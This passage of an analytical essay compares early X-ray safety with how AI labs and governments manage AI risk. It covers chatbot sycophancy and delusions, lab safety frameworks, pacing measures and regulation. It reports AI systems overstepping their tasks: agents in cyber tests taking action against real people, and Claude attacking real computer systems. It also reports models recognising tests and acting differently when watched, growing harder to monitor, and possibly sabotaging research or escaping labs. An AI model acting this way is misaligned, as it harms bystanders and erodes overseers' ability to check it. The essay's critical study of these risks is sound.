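The Vanderbilt count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where a clinician mentioned AI in the notes. The researchers consider their rate of 0.013 percent consistent with OpenAI's 0.07 percent, but the comparison means little because the first is the share of psychiatric patients affected over more than three years and the second is the share of all users flagged in a single week.

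It is often hard to isolate the chatbot's role in a single case. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s with drug-induced mania whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a user's vulnerability and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors. This fits the evidence better than an explanation based on the user or the chatbot alone, though it remains a hypothesis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the published cases cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

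Pusey and Caldwell's X-ray patients rarely differed more than fourfold in sensitivity, but people almost certainly differ much more in their vulnerability to delusion. That does not excuse a company with hundreds of millions of users, which can expect many of them to be vulnerable and can make its chatbot less sycophantic.

Prediction 2, that people will blame early injuries on bad technique or on the victim, is only half right. Anthropic, for example, suggested that its own staff might avoid the slowdown METR measured because they had learned which tasks to give Claude. That explanation is about technique, and it may well be correct. But users did not take all the blame for long. OpenAI faulted its own update soon after releasing it. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against the company, and the next month 42 state attorneys general told chatbot developers to reduce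 the harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs". X-ray makers faced nothing as coordinated in their first years.

### Who bears the gravest risk

The strongest objection to the comparison is that the worst dangers of AI do not fall especially on the people who build it. X-ray workers were injured first and most, so their injuries served as a warning to everyone else. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon, or that escaped its developer's control, would endanger people who had never heard of the lab. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use makes this problem worse. Agents inside a lab could sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's computers, and a lab that develops models in secret exposes the public to that risk without the public's knowledge or consent.

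AI researchers and their families would share in any catastrophe, so they have as much reason as anyone to prevent one. The biologists who paused their DNA research in 1974 show that people can act on a danger they share with the public before it has hurt anybody.

But people have much weaker incentives to limit a risk they share with everyone than one they bear personally. An American who began X-ray work between 1900 and 1903 had about a 2 percent chance of eventually dying from it, while a passerby had almost none. In a global catastrophe, a lab employee would be in about the same danger as anybody else. In a world of 8 billion people, a lab's 5,000 employees would bear less than a millionth of the expected deaths but collect a far larger share of the profits. Biologists also gave up little in the pause of 1974, whereas a lab that holds back a model may lose customers to a competitor.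 Radiologists changed their habits after years of seeing their colleagues' damaged hands, but a large accident with AI need not follow a similar series of small injuries.

The comparison with radiation researchers therefore works best for harms that build up inside labs, such as lost skill and misplaced trust in AI agents, and for small incidents that staff see before outsiders do. It works poorly for catastrophes, though it is a reminder that people close to a hazard often notice it before anyone with authority will listen.

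This weakens prediction 5, that practitioners will get protection before outsiders. ChatGPT users now have crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks and a model trained to handle distress, while engineers who fear losing their skills have had to look after themselves. The few laws that bear on internal use, in California and New York, are meant mainly to prevent catastrophic harm to the public. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues discuss both states' laws in a summary of the report on internal use. The prediction included an exception for dangers that could reach the public quickly, and chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years. It was also based on the assumption that practitioners would feel the harm most, and at AI labs they mostly have not. Users got attention once their cases reached the courts and newspapers, as the dial painters had. The contract workers who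 label disturbing text lack the engineers' influence and the users' numbers, and so far they have had the least protection of the three groups.

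## The limits AI labs have set for themselves, 2023 to 2026

AI companies wrote rules to prevent catastrophes before any had happened, whereas X-ray workers did not get a printed sheet of rules until 17 years after the first burns. The companies' rules, which they call safety frameworks, are published policies that set out which model capabilities or behaviors trigger which precautions. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

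The frameworks deal mainly with disasters that could reach the public, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. They have little to do with fading skills or users' delusions.

### How a framework works

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels of microbiology laboratories. Its 2023 policy put the models of the time at Level 2. Level 3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic promised not to release one until stronger safeguards were ready. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four areas of risk and promised to release only those rated medium or lower after safeguards were applied.

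The details differ, but the procedure is roughly the same at all three companies:

1. The company picks the dangers it will track, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research.
2. For each danger it describes a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must add precautions.
3. It tests its models at intervals, early enough to leave a margin. Google DeepMind first planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training.
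4. When a model reaches a threshold, or comes close, the company tightens its security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also strengthens its safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

A lab that reaches a capability threshold can therefore carry on with better protection, whereas someone who reaches the dose limit of 0.2 R a day has to stop. The threshold is more like the 1928 table, which let departments use any voltage up to 225,000 volts if they put enough lead around the tube.

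Anthropic first used its level 3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model did. Charles Leonard, by contrast, had wanted to eliminate every other cause of burns before blaming X-rays.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a list of goals. One was to get around its own weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a program that pays people who find ways around them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as October 6, almost three months ahead of target. The company had built an automated attacker and compared its results with those of the bounties it ran between April and September. This test is more definite than most promises in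 these documents, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed.

### The threshold for automated research

The best-documented threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build better models, their abilities could grow faster than anyone can develop safeguards.

In October 2024 Anthropic defined the threshold as two years of average progress in a single year. It measured progress in effective compute, meaning the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. It estimated that the effective compute behind the leading model had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years' progress in one was then

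35 × 35 ≈ 1,000

or roughly a thousandfold increase within a year.

Mutscheller had set the tolerance dose in a similar way, by taking the exposure in well-run departments as his standard. Neither number came from evidence about where harm begins. Mutscheller could at least point to healthy staff, but nobody has lived through a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so no one knows whether developers would lose control at twice the old pace, at five times or never. The figure is useful mainly as a prearranged point at which to stop and look, and only if somebody can tell when the lab has reached it.

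Anthropic makes that decision itself, although outsiders have begun to check it. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic judged that the models it had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR then spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could redact confidential material from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

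METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the gain to AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Its baseline is also a year in which AI was already doing part of the work, while the baseline in Anthropic's 2024 definition went back to 2018. So METR's doubling is not quite the one Anthropic had defined.

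The company's position changed within weeks. In an amended prospectus for its stock offering, it warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 9 it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, in another amendment, it declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements are compatible, because Anthropic based the declaration on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on "what we have observed from current models".

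Judging by forecast makes sense when something changes this fast, because a lab that waited for proof would always act too late. Engineers also calculate how much lead an X-ray room needs before anyone uses it, but they can measure the radiation afterward with a meter. The lab has no such way to check its forecast. The declaration appeared in a document that carries legal penalties for misleading investors, which may help explain why it was so direct.

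Earlier versions of the policy required much stricter security for the weights at this threshold. Three weeks after the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model, partly to improve that security. He presented the delay and several related measures as voluntary steps toward a law he would like Congress to pass.

### Rules that moved both ways

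Companies have rewritten their frameworks several times since 2023. The table lists the changes that bear most on strictness.

| Company and date | Change | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger | Dropped | Product rules would cover it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones | Loosened | Competition |
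| Anthropic, May 2025 | Used level 3 protections before confirming that a model needed them | Tightened | It could not rule out the danger |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tightened | Growing evidence of persuasive ability |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Gave up its promise to hold models back whatever other companies did | Loosened | Stopping alone might leave less careful companies in the lead |
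| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delayed training and paused releases | Tightened | Security, alignment and weak misuse filters |

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same month that it released, and then withdrew, the flattering update to GPT-4o. The persuasion category might not have caught the flattery, since it covered a model's power to change what people believe. Five months later Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework, so the companies did not agree on whether their frameworks should cover this kind of danger.

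Prediction 3 was that the first limits would rest on thin evidence and that later ones would be tighter. The first limits did rest on thin evidence, but later changes have gone in both directions, and Anthropic has dropped the most important commitment of 2023, its promise to hold models back regardless of what its rivals did. Three years is a short time to judge, since the first international X-ray limit lasted 16 years before the ICRP cut it. The reasons for loosening are a bigger problem for the prediction. Radiation committees recommended one limit for every hospital, and hospitals did not compete for patients by reducing their shielding. AI companies each write their own rules while selling competing products, so a rule that slows only one of them is hard to keep.

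### Counting compute

AI has no counterpart to the roentgen, so lawmakers have settled for compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. Regulators can count operations, and a company knows the figure before training starts. The 1928 committee chose tube voltage for similar reasons. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, and two models of equal size can behave differently.

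Tests of ability come closer to what matters. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, lets researchers compare models from different companies. But it covers mostly software work, and it doesn't show how a model would behave unobserved.

### Tests that the model can recognize

An X-ray meter gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is in the room, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognizes that it may be under test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, makes good behavior in a test a poor guide to behavior elsewhere. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of the problem. Small inconsistencies, such as a simulated tool that returns implausible data, can reveal that a model is being tested.

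Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests many models before their release. In tests reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

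The effect could be large. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of evaluations, evaluators will see misbehavior in 4 percent × 10 percent = 0.4 percent of cases, and will underestimate the rate 25-fold. This is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. The effect would also matter less if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, since it would then behave as carefully there. Evaluators can't tell how misleading the tests are until they also measure how often the model suspects a test in real conversations.

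More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they carry their own risks. AISI gave AI agents internet access so that its cybersecurity tests would resemble real attacks. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for. AISI reported this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its work around the end of September, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. A sealed test environment is safer, but a model can probably recognize it as a test more easily.

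### Reading a model from the inside

Companies therefore also watch models at work. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehavior. A common method is to have one model read another's actions and chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This works only while the model writes down what it is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

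*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the same trend at Anthropic, where Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. For years the team tried to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. A complete account proved difficult, and on December 3 Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months.

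Part of that work is monitoring a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes a request. Researchers can translate some of this activity into ordinary language, and Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its deployed models. The tools could catch a model that plans something it never writes down. They also help investigators reconstruct why a model did something harmful, as when Claude recently attacked real computer systems. But Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

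The monitors resemble the dental films of 1936, which could reveal a leak but not measure it. A clear film could not rule out harm. But film at least responded to every X-ray that reached it with enough energy, whereas a translation of a model's internal activity may leave out the part that matters.

The record so far is consistent with prediction 4, that a shared measure must come before a workable limit. Companies have written thresholds without a shared unit, but each company judges whether it has crossed its own, and even Anthropic and METR could not settle whether the July models had crossed one. Rules on security or internet access, which need no measure of danger, were easier to put into practice.

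### Amodei's measures of November 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI abilities so that work on the risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, he described what Anthropic had done and called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

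Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. He said it would last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment were not good enough by then. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime.

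Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse classifiers improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that some launches slipped as a result. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

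Under the newest measure, Anthropic's researchers will have to wait two weeks before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The rule resembles Rollins's test of his shielding in Boston, in which he exposed a photographic plate for seven minutes. Neither the two weeks nor the seven minutes came from a known boundary between safe and unsafe, but anyone inside the lab could tell whether people had kept to the limit.

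The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. Its estimates of the effect of these measures appear in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability.

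| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
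| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay gains so little time because research continues without the new model. A wait that applies to every new model adds up to more, because starting one generation late also delays the next. It still delays progress far less than a full stop would, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

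Lifland's figures are the middle of wide ranges, and the project thinks its own figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The estimates for the waits assume that the lab continues them throughout the period of rapid acceleration, which Anthropic has not promised to do. The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because both use the same model.

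Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that with a 60-day wait after every new model, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months after every new model.

Several critics thought the measures much too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and judged that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might remain, in which case 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

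Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction and saw some value in practicing the technique. But he expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so he thinks a slowdown of that length would probably need an international agreement.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in a forum post. One reader there wondered whether the pause delayed anything, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining its models anyway. Another replied that such a public statement would invite a whistleblower if it were false. The staff moves are harder to dismiss, because they reduce the company's capabilities work whatever its training schedule.

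### Commercial competition

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who could stop their own experiments, these employees cannot stop their companies' work by signing a statement.

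Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. When job candidates chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice soon afterward. He calls this a race to the top, and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, which also speeds up everybody else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for speed as well as a race for safety. He argues that this is a bad bargain if even the best company's precautions are inadequate.

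Large spending commitments make restraint expensive. Anthropic's October filing to investors listed roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Within five weeks the company had announced a delay of its own, so his reading was too pessimistic, though only slightly if the delay amounts to just two or three days. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, the head of Google DeepMind had credited the lab's recent progress to AI that helps improve AI.

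### Laws and institutes

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest legal duties. Companies that make the largest general-purpose models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

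*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that US states have led the country in regulating AI. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation but does not set the thresholds in the companies' frameworks. It holds each company to a rule that the company wrote and can rewrite, whereas national regulators who adopted the ICRP's dose limits were enforcing a number that nobody at the regulated plant had chosen.

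President Trump's administration has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves, according to Chan and Huamani. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law under which:

- companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally;
- government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee;
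- companies would have to wait before using a new model to improve its successors;
- the government could block a release, or even internal training and use, that posed an unacceptable risk.

Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages their use throughout the industry. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over every decision, because the science of assessing the models' risks is immature. He still prefers blocking power to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

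The main dispute in Washington is whether a federal law should override state laws. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would have overridden so many state laws that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than no bill. In November Amodei wrote instead that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

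The closest international counterpart to the 1928 committee is a network of government institutes that study AI safety. Britain founded the first institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States followed at once. The network first met a year later, in San Francisco, with ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. In December 2025 it replaced the word "safety" in its name with "measurement". The institutes can develop shared tests, much as physicists compared their X-ray instruments in the 1920s, but most cannot order a company to do anything. Outside the network, the United States and China have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents.

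On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Like the advice of 1928, the plan relies on principles that governments may or may not turn into law.

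These events mostly support prediction 6, that a prominent death or press attention will prompt formal committees. The Bletchley summit followed a year of headlines about ChatGPT, though no death, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies in time for it. The AI Act fits the prediction less well because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later. The institutes' own accidents have also mattered, since AISI changed its testing after an incident that it made public itself.

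### The control rod and its critics

Amodei describes the waiting period as a "control rod" that would keep AI from speeding up its own development without limit. In a reactor, control rods absorb neutrons, and operators push them in further when instruments show the chain reaction growing too fast. Labs have no such instrument for AI research. METR needed 11 weeks of access to estimate how fast Anthropic's research had been progressing.

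Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology usually have weapons in mind. The nonproliferation researcher Ian Stewart argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency might be a poor model for regulating AI. The agency's inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and detectable, while anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments cannot keep advanced AI in a few hands, because much of the knowledge needed to build it is already public. Proposals for controlling AI often focus on the advanced chips used for training because they are easier to track.

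These objections are weaker against a comparison with radiation protection, which never depended on keeping X-ray tubes scarce. The rules that eventually worked governed how people used the tubes.

Another objection to both comparisons is that AI models change every few months, so a safeguard that works on one may fail on the next. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Radiation follows fixed physical laws, and a thickness of lead that stopped the rays in 1928 would stop them today. Standard-setters had decades to correct their errors about the tolerance dose, because workers' doses mostly fell in the meantime. At AI labs, capabilities are rising while evaluators are still working out how to measure them.
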